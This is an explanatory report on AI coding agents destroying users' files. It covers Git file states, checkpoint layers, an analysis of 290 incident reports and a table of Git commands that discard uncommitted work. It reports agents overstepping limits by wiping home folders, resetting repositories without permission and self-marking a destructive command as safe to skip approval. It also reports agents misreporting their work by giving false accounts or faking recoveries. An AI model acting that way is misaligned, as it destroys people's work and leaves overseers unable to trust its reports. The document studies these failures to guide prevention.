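# When AI agents delete data: the timing of destructive steps and checkpoints

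## What a checkpoint protects and when agents delete things

AI coding agents are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by editing files and running commands. They sometimes delete or overwrite data that their users wanted to keep. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% ended in permanent loss of some or all of the data. Whether a deletion does lasting harm depends mostly on whether another copy of the data survived.

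In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to add a search page to a website. The agent writes the code, the tests pass, and the developer asks it to tidy the folder before the commit, the step that records the project's state in its history. The folder holds some scratch files from testing and `synonyms.txt`, a list the developer typed by hand that morning. The agent deletes them all. The developer had never committed `synonyms.txt`, so the history has no copy to restore. If the developer had committed the list before the cleanup, one command would have brought it back.

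### The agent loop, the harness and the shell

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by OpenAI's agent Codex. When the user types a request, a program sends it to the language model with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The program runs the tool call, appends the result to the text so far and queries the model again. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so a destructive step (an action that deletes, overwrites or discards data) can come well into a task, when nobody is watching.

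The harness is the program around the model. In the words of a glossary from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness asks the user for approval if the settings require it, and it may save copies of files.

Agents access files through the harness's built-in tools or through its shell tool. When an agent edits a file with a built-in tool, the harness makes the edit itself, so it can copy the old contents first. The shell tool passes a command to the shell, the operating system's command interpreter, which can run almost any program, including `rm` to delete files, `git`, or a script the agent has just written. The harness then has only the command's text, which Zhong and colleagues point out is a poor guide to which files will change. Of the six harnesses they compared, only Cursor has a built-in tool named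 for deletion. In the others, deleting a file usually means running a shell command.

Shell commands normally run with the user's own privileges. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Some harnesses can confine commands to a sandbox, which limits the files they can reach, but everything inside the sandbox is still exposed. An unconfined agent could therefore delete any copy that the user could delete from the command line.

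### Five files in one Git repository

Most software projects keep their history in Git, a version control system that stores commits in a folder named `.git` inside the project. The command `git add` copies a file's current contents to a staging area, and the next commit records whatever is there. *Recording Changes to the Repository*, a chapter of Git's official handbook, classifies files by which of these steps they have reached. Suppose the agent deletes all five files in the website project but leaves `.git` alone.

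- `index.html` is committed, and nobody has changed it since. Git can restore it in full.
- `search.py` is modified. Yesterday's commit holds it, but the developer has edited it all day. Git can restore yesterday's version, and today's edits are gone.
- `results.html` is new and staged. No commit holds it, yet Git can restore it as it stood at the last `git add`. Any later edits are gone.
- `synonyms.txt` is untracked, meaning that nobody has ever added it. Git has no copy.
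- `.env`, which holds passwords for a test server, is ignored. The project's `.gitignore` file lists it so that nobody commits it by accident. Git has no copy of this one either.

The staged file survives because `git add` writes a full copy of its contents into `.git`, as Git's tutorial on its object database shows. Even if a later command clears the staging area, the copy remains without a filename, and the repair tool `git fsck` can find it. By default, Git's periodic cleanup removes such copies once they are two weeks old, according to its configuration manual.

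According to Git's *Undoing Things*, committed work is almost always recoverable, but lost work that was never committed is "likely never to be seen again". Uncommitted work here means every change in the project folder that is not in a commit, including files that Git has never tracked. Of these, ignored files are a particular concern because, as Zhong and colleagues note, they are often the sensitive or large ones.

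Git also gives little warning of the worst losses. After the deletion, `git status`, the command that lists pending changes, reports the three tracked files as deleted and prints nothing about `synonyms.txt` or `.env`. An untracked file disappears from that list whether it is committed or deleted. Either action can produce the message "working tree clean", so both look equally successful to an agent told to leave a clean folder.

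### Layers of protection

A checkpoint is any saved state from which someone can restore work, such as a commit. A snapshot is a copy of files, a disk or a database at one moment, usually made automatically. A backup is a copy kept apart from the original. A typical developer has several of these, with different gaps.

| Layer | What it covers | What triggers it | Could an agent with the user's permissions destroy it? |
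| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editor undo and file history | Files changed or saved in the editor | The editor, at each change or save | Yes, it sits in memory or in the user's own folders |
| Harness checkpoint | Files edited with the harness's built-in tools | The harness, at each prompt or edit | Yes, if it sits in the user's own folders |
| Local commit | Files that someone added, as they stood at that moment | The user, or the agent on request | Yes, by deleting `.git` |
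| Remote copy | Commits that someone pushed to a server | The user or the agent, with `git push` | Often, if the user's login allows overwriting or deleting branches |
| Filesystem snapshot | Every file in the chosen folders or disk, tracked or not | A schedule or an administrator | Usually only with administrator rights |
| Separate backup | Whatever the backup plan includes, as of its last run | A schedule | No, if its login is out of the agent's reach |

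The harness checkpoint is the layer most likely to mislead, because it covers less than its name suggests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints, by default for about 30 days. It does not track changes that shell commands make, so if the agent removes `synonyms.txt` with `rm`, rewinding the session does not restore the file.

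Local commits are safer, but they are still ordinary files. Git keeps a log in `.git/logs` of where each branch has pointed, and Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* explains how to use it to recover commits that no branch reaches any more. An agent that deletes `.git` removes the commits, the staged copies and this log. A colleague's clone would still help, since cloning downloads the whole history, but it would include only commits that someone had pushed.

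Snapshots on filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs include untracked and ignored files. But Zhong and colleagues point out that they cover only folders selected in advance and mix the agent's changes with everyone else's, and that rolling back a whole filesystem can discard the user's unrelated work. Snapshots are therefore better for recovering one lost file than for undoing an agent's session.

In *Remediation*, Vanlightly argues that someone has to arrange recovery before anything goes wrong, because "without controls, there may be nothing left to reverse". He lists read-only backups among the proven methods. He also doubts that agents should do the repairs. In one of his examples, Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, carried on as if it had succeeded, and lost the user's files by "moving" them there. It then based its attempts to recover them on the same false assumption. Some actions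 cannot be undone, and file checkpoints do not reverse external effects such as payments or sent emails.

*Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* (Prejsnar, 2026), a bug report about the code editor Cursor and its built-in agent, shows how the layers work in practice. It describes a large code reorganization that began while the folder held a lot of uncommitted work. The agent started several helper agents in that same folder, and they overwrote each other's edits. To recover, the agent reportedly used Git commands that discard uncommitted work, `git reset --hard` and a cleanup similar to `git clean`. The earlier work was lost, along with policy files that had never been committed.

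Cursor's support staff suggested recovering the lost work from leftover Git objects, the editor's Timeline (its own file history), Cursor's checkpoints or the version history in Windows. They warned that Git usually cannot recover such work and that the checkpoints do not cover changes made by terminal commands. They thought the Timeline offered the best chance of recovering the policy files.

Incidents like this can be compared by the task, the point in the workflow when the loss happened, the command, the newest surviving copy and what the user recovered. In Prejsnar's case, the agent was reorganizing code and lost the work through a hard reset and a cleanup while undoing a failed attempt. The last commit was the newest copy of the tracked files that was sure to survive, and the policy files had no such copy. Prejsnar reports that the agent rewrote part of the lost work, but does not report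 recovering any of it.

### The unprotected interval

A checkpoint is usable if it covers the data in question and survives the destructive step. A commit does not cover an ignored file, and a backup folder inside the project does not survive if the agent deletes the project. The unprotected interval is the time since a file's last usable checkpoint, so it measures how much work a deletion would destroy. In the website example, the interval is zero for `index.html`, a day's editing for `search.py` and the whole life of the file for `synonyms.txt`.

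Two user reports from 2026 show the difference that a commit makes. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, Google's coding tool ran a script that opened each file for writing, which empties it, before reading it. The script emptied about 54 source files, some 6,000 lines in all. The tool's undo had no visible effect. The user restored the files from Git but lost whatever was uncommitted. In *Source file deletion*, a Cursor user checked in three files and later found them gone. Nobody established the cause, but the user called the files "easily recoverable".

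### Six points in a workflow

This section groups destructive steps by when the agent took them, whatever the larger task was. Prejsnar's agent, for example, was reorganizing code, but it destroyed the work while backing out of a failure. Most cases fall at one of six points in an agent's work.

- Setting up, when the agent installs tools or prepares folders. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on GPT-5.6: the model tried to redefine the variable that names the user's home folder, to get a temporary directory, and deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened with full access and no sandbox.
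- Editing, when the agent writes or rewrites files, as in the Antigravity case.
- Undoing a failed attempt, as in Prejsnar's.
- Cleanup before a commit or a push. In *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands*, a server had refused a push because its folder was not clean. The agent ran a command that moved untracked files, among them credentials that the application needed, into Git's stash, a holding area for unfinished work. They disappeared from the folder, but the stash held a copy.
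- The end of a session, when the agent removes its temporary files and stops what it started.
- Later maintenance, when someone asks for old files to be sorted, merged or archived. Zhong and colleagues mention an agent that deleted files it had orders to archive.

Some deletions are hard to classify. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports asking Codex for a repository free of "generated/runtime junk" and losing a small folder outside the project. That could count as cleanup or as maintenance, depending on whether a commit was about to follow.

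### Two questions about timing

The suspicion that losses cluster at moments without a usable checkpoint combines two claims. Let *p* be the chance that an agent takes a wrong destructive step at a given moment, and *w* the work done since the last usable checkpoint. The expected loss is then *p* × *w*. The first claim is that *p* is higher when *w* is large, so agents err more often when more work is unprotected. The second is that errors destroy more work when *w* is large, which is true by definition even if *p* stays the same.

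Losses can cluster heavily even if an agent is equally likely to delete data at any time, because a deletion destroys more work when the last commit is older. Suppose an agent works for eight hours, and the developer first commits after four hours and then every half hour. Deletions happen at random times, and each wipes out everything since the last commit. Half of them fall in the first four hours and destroy two hours of work on average. The other half destroy fifteen minutes on average. Nearly nine-tenths of the lost work then comes from one of the nine intervals.

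*p* itself may also vary. Cleanup requires deletion commands, so the agent has more chances to delete the wrong thing. Late in a long session, the harness condenses the conversation to save space, and Zhong and colleagues trace 28 of their reports to instructions lost this way. After a failed attempt, the agent may resort to a drastic reset, and the developer has probably not committed the work, because few people commit broken code. But agents spend far more steps editing than cleaning up, so even a low error rate during editing could account for many of the deletions.

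If *p* jumps during cleanup, it makes sense to require approval for deletions at that point. If only *w* varies, more frequent checkpoints would be enough at any point in the task. Public reports are weak evidence for telling the two cases apart, because people seldom file bug reports about deletions they can reverse with one command. A fair test has to count all deletions, including harmless ones, and compare the rate per cleanup step with the rate per editing step.

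## What 290 public reports show about timing

Zhong and colleagues did not classify the 290 reports by when in the workflow each loss happened, but their paper includes a one-line description of each report, which allows a rough count.

### Where the reports come from

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the 290, 205 are GitHub issues, which are public bug reports that users file against software projects. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61) account for more than half. These counts also depend on how many people use each tool and where they complain about it, so they don't show which tools are most dangerous.

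Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and any case in which the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. They sorted the rest into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (someone demonstrated an attack) and 83 weaknesses (a flaw with no demonstrated impact). The figures on impact cover only the 207 incidents and exploits.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to settle the categories. An agent then labelled all 290, including those 100, so that its labels could be compared with the hand labels. The researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The methods section doesn't say how often the agent's labels matched the hand labels, so I would not read much into differences of a few percentage points.

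### What the agents did and what users got back

Each row below leaves out the reports for which the answer is unknown, so the rows have different totals.

| Dimension | Shares |
| --- | --- |
| Operation | Writing 44%, deleting 39%, leaking secrets 17% |
| Scope | Harm beyond the project folder 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| Agent's reaction | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognized the harm and apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
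| User's awareness | Noticed immediately 83%, noticed later 10%, stayed unaware 8% |
| Recovery | Easy 31%, possible with substantial effort 29%, partial permanent loss 17%, total permanent loss 23% |

The last row is the most relevant to timing. The paper's example of a partial loss is a day's uncommitted work. Everything up to the last commit was still in Git, so the damage depended on how old that commit was. Its example of a total loss is personal data with no backup, which would have been the same loss at any hour. So although 40% of cases ended in permanent loss, perhaps only the partial losses, 17% of all cases, were mainly about timing. This split is crude because some partial losses will have other explanations, such as a backup that covered only half the files.

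In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project, where even recent project commits offer no protection.

### A recount by point in the workflow

The recount below uses only the printed descriptions, with two exceptions noted under the table. It covers discarded uncommitted work and damage during cleanup, two kinds of loss that fit the suspicion about unprotected moments, and includes ordinary editing for comparison. The R numbers are from the paper.

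| Group | Clear cases | Doubtful cases | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discarded uncommitted or stashed work | R17, R40, R43, R44, R51, R87, R130, R142, R143, R144, R155, R251, R252 | R42, R69, R74, R82, R182, R189, R224, R269 | 13 to 21 |
| Cleanup | R1 and R4 (one event), R68, R72, R98, R115, R175, R218, R274 | R52, R70, R74, R90, R129, R143, R185, R275, R286 | 7 to 17 |
| Ordinary editing | R2, R66, R100, R106, R108, R114, R131, R136, R165, R177, R180, R183, R187, R188, R190–R192, R198, R203, R221, R224, R240, R256, R261, R267, R270–R273, R289 | R102, R105, R111, R117, R148, R166, R233, R257, R269, R277 | 30 to 40 |

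A case of discarded work is clear if the description calls the lost work uncommitted, unstaged, untracked or stashed. It is doubtful if the description only names a Git command that discards such work, or measures the loss in hours, days, sessions or unpushed commits.

In the clear cleanup cases, the agent was cleaning up, clearing a cache or removing old working copies. In the doubtful ones, it deleted a build folder, its own output or something it thought was unneeded, or it discarded changes to make a code submission look clean. Moves that ended in deletion don't count as cleanup. The editing group covers cases where an agent damaged a file's contents while changing it, and its doubtful cases are mostly bugs in an editing tool.

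Two reports count as cleanup cases because of information outside their descriptions. R175 counts because the title of its linked forum thread mentions cleanup. R218 counts because the paper's text describes a user who turned off delete protection so that Cursor could remove duplicate files, and who later lost 90% of the project. The paper cites R219 for this, but the description of R218 is the one that matches. The lower bound of 7 treats R68 and R72 as one event, since both describe Claude Code wiping a home folder during cleanup. R1 and R4 are also both about one wiped drive, so the paper's removal of duplicates missed at least one.

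The first two groups, which cover the suspected moments, together contain between 20 and 36 events after removing the overlap. If all of these are among the 158 confirmed incidents, they make up a substantial minority, between an eighth and just under a quarter. Ordinary editing produced more reports than either group.

A recent commit would usually have helped in the discarded-work group, because the agent destroyed the changes but left the history intact. It would have saved little in the cleanup group, where people needed a copy stored somewhere else. Five of the eight clear events in that group hit a home folder, Windows profile folders or a whole drive. The other three destroyed a workspace, a project together with its `.git` folder, and a backup of a project's history.

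A more basic problem than the count's imprecise boundaries is that people mostly report resets that destroy work. A hard reset in a folder with no uncommitted changes normally destroys nothing, so nobody reports it, but the same command in a folder with a day's uncommitted edits leads to a bug report. The size of the first group therefore can't show that agents tend to reset at bad moments. It may only reflect that resets at other times are harmless and go unreported.

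Most descriptions also omit when in the task the loss happened, so the cleanup count is probably too low. For example, the recount leaves out R171, the forum thread about Codex on Windows. One user in that thread had asked for a repository free of junk, but the description of R171 includes only the 370 GB that Codex deleted outside the project.

### Why complaints come from unprotected moments

Differences in reporting alone can make mistakes seem more common when work is unprotected. Suppose agents run 1,000 destructive commands, 200 of them when the affected work has no usable checkpoint. If 5% of the commands in each group are mistakes, there are 10 unprotected mistakes and 40 protected ones. Suppose people report 90% of the unprotected mistakes, because they have lost work, but only 5% of the protected ones, because they can restore the files. That produces 9 reports of unprotected mistakes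 and 2 of protected ones.

So 9 of 11 reports (82%) come from unprotected moments, even though only a fifth of the mistakes happened then and the agent was no more careless at those times.

Changing the agent's behaviour in this example makes little difference. In the table below, the protected group stays at 40 mistakes and 2 reports throughout.

| Error rate at unprotected moments | Mistakes there | Expected reports from there | Share of all reports |
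| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% (half the protected rate) | 5 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 5% (the same) | 10 | 9 | 82% |
| 10% (double) | 20 | 18 | 90% |

An agent that is twice as careful with unprotected work can still generate most of its complaints there. The ratio of unprotected to protected reports is the product of three ratios, which compare how many commands run in each group, how often they go wrong, and how often people report the mistakes. Public reports give only the product, not the individual ratios.

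The reporting rates in this example are invented, and 5% may be too low for protected mistakes. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 60% of cases with a known outcome were recoverable, so people do complain about mistakes they can undo. But equal error rates can produce the observed 40:60 split between permanent and recoverable losses without a large gap in reporting. If a fifth of destructive commands are unprotected, as assumed above, and permanent losses are treated as the unprotected mistakes, people would need to report permanent losses about 2.7 times as often as recoverable ones. That seems plausible to me.

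Two other sources suggest that harmless mistakes go unrecorded. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer's six-week study of rules for coding agents in one repository, built its list of failures from commits, change logs and audit reports. The list omits minor mistakes that the developer corrected in chat, because they left no trace in those records, even though the developer was studying failures.

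Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public disclosures about AI agents. In 92 of these, the system failed with no attacker involved, and 87 of the 92 caused real harm. Their rules admit near misses, so the shortage of them suggests that people rarely publish them. (It could also mean that near misses are harder to find.)

Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates, because it doesn't count how often people use agents. They cite NASA's similar caution that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system cannot establish the total frequency of an event or a stable trend. The registry's figures also depend heavily on where the records come from. Among the 336 cases in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share is 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

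### What bad timing costs

The size of a loss, unlike the error rate, can be calculated from the time since the last commit. If a developer commits every four hours, a mistake at a random time destroys two hours of work on average, while one just before the commit destroys all four. Cleaning up right before a commit therefore doubles the average amount of work lost per mistake, even if mistakes are no more frequent then.

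Real gaps between commits are uneven, which makes random mistakes more expensive. A random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, in proportion to its length *T*, and the average loss within that gap is *T*/2. Averaging over all gaps gives

mean loss = E[*T*²] / (2E[*T*]),

where E[*T*] is the average gap and E[*T*²] the average of the squared gaps. Take equal numbers of 1-hour and 7-hour gaps. The average gap is still four hours and the average square is (1 + 49)/2 = 25, so the mean loss is 25/8 = 3.125 hours. The long gaps are only half of the gaps but cover seven-eighths of the time.

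If the agent cleans up once before every commit, short and long gaps between commits count equally, so a mistake at that point still loses four hours of work on average. That is now 28% more than a mistake at a random time would lose, down from 100% more.

With even more irregular commits, the pattern reverses, and a mistake at a random time destroys more work on average than one just before a commit. Suppose a developer makes nine commits at 1-hour intervals and then works for 31 hours before the tenth. The average gap is again four hours, but a mistake at a random time now destroys about 12 hours of work on average, three times as much as one just before a commit. This happens whenever the standard deviation of the gaps exceeds their mean. A reminder to commit after a few hours would help such a developer more than special care during cleanup.

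The reports are consistent with long gaps between commits. Some descriptions give the amount of work discarded: 6 hours (R142), 11.5 hours (R252), about a day (R40), two days (R43) and three days (R51). These figures shouldn't be read as typical intervals between commits, because the sample favours long gaps for two reasons. A mistake at a random time is more likely to fall in a long gap, and people have more reason to report a large loss.

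A snapshot taken one minute before the destructive step limits the loss to about a minute of work, whether the last commit was an hour or a week ago. YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, applies this idea by saving a snapshot after every command by default. If the snapshot misses a tenth of the work at risk, the developer with 1-hour and 7-hour gaps still loses about 19 minutes of work on average when a mistake happens at a random time.

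### The disputed `git reset` report

All of this assumes that the agent caused the damage, which can be hard to establish. On 29 March 2026, mthwsjc_ (2026) shared a bug report on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in a post titled *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*. The report claimed that Claude Code ran `git reset --hard origin/main` every ten minutes. That command forces the project's tracked files back to the last version fetched from the server's main branch and discards uncommitted changes to them.

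The next day, AIToolly's *Claude Code Bug Report* (2026) presented this as a critical bug in version 2.1.87. The evidence looked good. Git's log of branch movements showed resets in a regular pattern. The reporter had also checked every tenth of a second for running `git` programs and found none around the resets, which seemed to mean that Claude Code was performing them internally.

Commenters on Hacker News were soon sceptical. One investigated, found nothing in Claude Code that ran this command, and guessed that the user had scheduled a recurring prompt. Another objected that the monitoring could miss a Git command, which can start and finish within a tenth of a second. Others suspected a scheduled system job, a prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads) or user error.

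They were right to doubt the report, though they had the details wrong. Zhang Yao recounts in *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset* that the reporter eventually traced the resets to a separate tool of their own. The tool used GitPython, a library for controlling Git from Python, to hard-reset a folder each time it checked for updates. It was configured to use the folder where Claude Code was working.

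Zhang Yao thinks the case was hard to diagnose partly because such libraries don't launch the `git` program. But GitPython normally does launch it, so the commenter's explanation about fast commands is more likely.

The best clue was that the resets came every ten minutes regardless of the task, as if on a timer, whereas an agent's destructive steps usually follow from what it is doing. The report named the right command but was wrong about who ran it. It is not among the 290, but any such collection could easily contain a similar mistake. As Zhang Yao notes, other reports of Claude Code running hard resets without permission still stand, and R42 is one of them.

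Even when a report blames the right product, the model may not have caused the problem. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, all of a user's uncommitted changes disappeared during an agent session. Cursor's support replied that the cause appeared to be a bug in one of the editor's internal workspace operations, which had run the Git commands without asking, and that the changes should still be recoverable from the stash. A tally of what agents do just before a commit would count this event as a choice by the model, and asking the model to be more careful would not prevent it.

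Zhong and colleagues found that such mixed causes are normal. The harness contributed to 218 of their 290 reports, the model to 168 and the user to 105. Many reports had more than one of these causes. In 80 reports, for instance, the user had let the agent act without approving each step.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked the accuracy of public accounts by having AI agents compare 253 reported incidents with the most detailed source available. The agents confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

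Completely false blame therefore looks rare, but 30% of the records had a wrong detail, and a study of timing depends on details. The check can also miss errors because the most detailed source is sometimes the victim's own account. For example, the `git reset` report would probably have passed on 30 March.

### Later datasets

Several larger or more careful collections appeared in 2026, and some come close to recording timing. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues and confirmed 547 safety failures in everyday use of coding tools. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations and 170 led to data loss.

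More than 65% of the failures arose during bug fixing and setup or configuration tasks. These categories describe what the user wanted but don't show which step the agent had reached, since a bug fix can include editing, undoing a failed attempt and cleaning up. Bug fixing may also lead the list simply because people ask for it so often. The annotations include severity, contributing factors and downstream impact, but not the age of the last checkpoint.

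*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) has the best chronology. It reconstructs 30 episodes as timelines, from what the user expected to how they recovered.

No report described the user noticing a problem before the action began. Nine users noticed one during the action, five after it but before further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. Yan chose well-documented cases and warns that these counts are not rates. The coding covers when people noticed and how much work the repair took, but not when they had last saved.

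The newest checkpoint is not always usable, as one of Yan's episodes shows. Claude Code wrote an invisible null byte into a text file. The user committed, pushed and backed up the damaged file, and noticed the problem only days later. Restoring the backup brought the corruption back. When people discover damage late, as in 10% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues could classify, the relevant interval starts at the last copy made before the damage.

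Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security software and has an interest in a high total, so the collection is more useful as a list of cases to check than as statistics.

Data loss was the most common harm in Wang and colleagues' catalog, occurring in 32 of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. The catalog also comes closest to labeling one of the suspected moments, with a root cause called failure escalation, in which an agent's attempt to recover from an error grows into the harm. Only 2 of 67 incidents with coding agents have this cause, while in 21 the agent acted on the wrong target. But each incident gets a single cause, the one closest to the agent's decision, so a botched recovery that acted on the wrong folder could count as a wrong target.

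Their experimental method is more promising for studying timing than their catalog of reports. They rebuilt incidents offline, paired each with a control that lacked only the hazard blamed for the harm, and ran current models on both versions. Across 108 replications, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. The same design could keep the project and its uncommitted files fixed and change only the stage of the workflow, for example by asking the agent to edit in one version and to tidy up in the other. Because the experimenter would count every run, including harmless ones, the result would not depend on which incidents people report.

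## Git commands that discard uncommitted work

Git has several commands for discarding changes, because programmers often abandon an experiment and want the last good version back. If an agent runs one of them in a folder that also holds someone's uncommitted work, it can discard some or all of that work too, depending on the command and the state of each file. In the website project, `index.html` is committed, `search.py` has a day of uncommitted edits, `results.html` is new and staged, `synonyms.txt` is untracked and `.env` is ignored.

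### What each command destroys

`git restore` and `git checkout` can both replace a file with an older version, which Git takes from the staging area by default. If nobody has staged today's edits to `search.py`, the staging area still holds yesterday's version, and either command erases today's edits. If you specify a commit, `git checkout` also overwrites the staged copy, according to Git's documentation.

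`git checkout` is easy to misread because it can either switch branches or replace files. `git checkout main` switches to the branch called `main`, and normally fails if that would overwrite local edits. `git checkout main file.txt`, an example from Git's manual, replaces the file without a confirmation prompt.

`git reset --hard` resets the staging area and every tracked file to the last commit. It deletes `results.html` because that file is in the staging area but not in that commit. It usually leaves untracked files alone, unless one is in the way of a file that Git needs to write. `git clean` deletes only untracked files. By default, it requires the `-f` (force) option. Adding `-d` extends it to untracked folders, and adding `-x` extends it to ignored files.

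`git stash drop` deletes one set of changes from the stash.

The reflog mentioned in the table is Git's log of where branches have pointed. Dangling objects are contents stored in `.git` that no branch or filename leads to any more.

| Command | What it destroys | Reflog | Dangling objects | Editor history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `git restore .` or `git checkout -- .` | Today's edits to `search.py`, and edits to `results.html` since `git add` | No help | No help | May hold both |
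| `git reset --hard` | Today's edits to `search.py` and all of `results.html` | Only commits, if the reset moved the branch | `results.html` as last staged | May hold both |
| `git clean -fd` | `synonyms.txt` | No help | No help | May hold it |
| `git clean -fdx` | `synonyms.txt` and `.env` | No help | No help | May hold both |
| `git stash drop` | Nothing in the folder, only the stashed copy | No help | The whole stash, until Git prunes it | May hold some versions |
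| `rm -rf .git` | Nothing else in the folder, but all local commits, staged copies and stashes | Gone | Gone | May hold some versions |

Staging a new file therefore exposes it to a hard reset but also leaves a copy that the developer can recover. In R44, one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, Claude Code ran a hard reset without checking for untracked or staged files and destroyed three of them. `git fsck --lost-found` could still have helped recover any that the user had staged. The command writes the copies to a folder inside `.git` without their original filenames, so the user has to open them to find the right one.

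A dropped stash is easier to recover because it is a commit and keeps its filenames. Git's manual suggests a command that lists unreachable merge commits with "WIP" in the message. Git uses that label by default, so the command misses stashes with custom messages. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, someone dropped the stash before realizing anybody needed it, but `git fsck` still found the commit, with changes to 45 files.

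kingarrrt, in *agent deletes user's .git*, describes how Gemini CLI deleted a repository's history by a roundabout route. The agent was repairing a submodule, a repository nested inside another one. It renamed the submodule's `.git` folder to `.git.bak` as a backup and completed the repair. Then, in its cleanup step, it took the backup for a temporary file of its own and deleted it. The user got the history back from a ZFS snapshot.

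### Preparing a commit or pull request

A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of commits into a project. It can't include uncommitted edits, so an agent doesn't need to remove them before opening one. The agent can stage and commit the files it wants and leave the rest of the folder as it is.

In R143, Codex with GPT-5.2 discarded the user's unrelated uncommitted changes with `git restore` to make a "clean" pull request. In *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, a Cursor forum thread from about May 2026, a user with some 20 changed files asked for a pull request containing only the interface changes. The agent made the pull request but deleted the other changes, which the user estimated at three-quarters of the progress in that conversation.

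An instruction meant to protect files can also lead an agent to discard changes to them. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user showed the agent the output of `git status` and told it not to commit certain files. The agent ran `git restore` on them, including a bibliography to which the user had just added entries. This followed the instruction literally, because a restored file matches the last commit, leaving nothing to commit. The user could not find the new entries in Git or in Cursor's history.

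Sometimes a clean folder really is required, as in *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands*, where the server had refused the push. The reporter suspects that telling an agent to handle everything adds to the pressure to make the push work in one pass. The agent ran `git stash` with the `-u` option, which also stashes untracked files. A plain `git stash` would have left the credentials in the folder.

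### Undoing a failed attempt

Git's commands for discarding changes return a file to its last recorded version, which may be much older than the agent's mistake. Suppose a developer has been editing `search.py` since nine o'clock without staging or committing anything, and at noon the agent makes a change that breaks the file. Running `git checkout -- search.py` to undo that change also removes the developer's three hours of edits.

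This is roughly what happened in *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics (how can an AI Panic)*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum. The agent ran `git checkout` to discard bad code it had generated, which also wiped the user's uncommitted work in three source files. It had marked the command `SafeToAutoRun`, so the harness ran it without user approval. R4, one of the reports about a wiped drive, involves the same flag.

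When asked about it, the agent said it had wrongly assumed the command was safe because it was trying to undo its own code quickly. This explanation is plausible, but the model produced it after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command. The agent also promised never to mark such a command as safe again, but the promise will have no effect in the next session unless someone saves it where that session will load it.

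In the same conversation, the agent said it still had the exact changes it had wiped and offered to put them back, which Git could not do. This can work if the agent read the files or displayed their changes before destroying them, because the session log keeps that text. In R165, a user recovered work from the conversation history after Codex had cut 3,000 lines from a file. But the user should check the result independently of what the agent says. In R130, Codex deleted uncommitted files twice and made up claims about restoring them from Git. In R17, Claude Code deleted all unstaged files while restructuring commits, passed off old files as a recovery, and then deleted everything again.

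A rollback can also make an earlier error worse. In R269, Gemini CLI overwrote large files with only the fragments it had read, then ran `git checkout` to repair them. The checkout restored the last recorded version, without any later work.

### Several workers in one folder

In Prejsnar's case, helper agents running in parallel overwrote uncommitted work, and the git rollback used to recover was also destructive. The user had asked for a reorganization in many parts and told the agent not to stop until it had finished them all. In its reply to *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, Cursor explained that nothing had coordinated which files each helper agent could write. Auto-Run, a setting that lets the agent run terminal commands without asking, then allowed the rollback to proceed unattended.

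In R43, Claude Code ran `git reset --hard origin/main` in the main project folder while other instances were in use, and destroyed uncommitted infrastructure work.

More often the other worker is the user. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a thread from October 2025, the reporter says that whenever someone edits, adds or moves files while Codex is working, Codex restores those files to the previous commit as "clean up". In R155, several users lost manual edits this way, through `git reset`, `git checkout` or `rm`.

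*Agent trying to do git diff/git status* (early 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 in Cursor had begun checking the list of changed files at the end of nearly every task. When it found edits by the user or another agent, it treated them as its own accidental changes and tried to revert them.

The mistake is understandable because Git records an author for each commit but not for uncommitted changes. `git status` and `git diff` show which files differ from the last commit and how, but not who changed them. The agent can only compare those files with its conversation, which the harness may have condensed or started after the user's edits. A change the agent doesn't recognize could be the user's work, another agent's work, the output of an automatic formatter, or the agent's own mistake.

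Users also complain about agents that change more than they should, so checking for stray changes is a good habit when nobody else uses the folder. It causes problems when the agent assumes it made every change it finds. OpenAI now trains its coding models on this kind of conflict.

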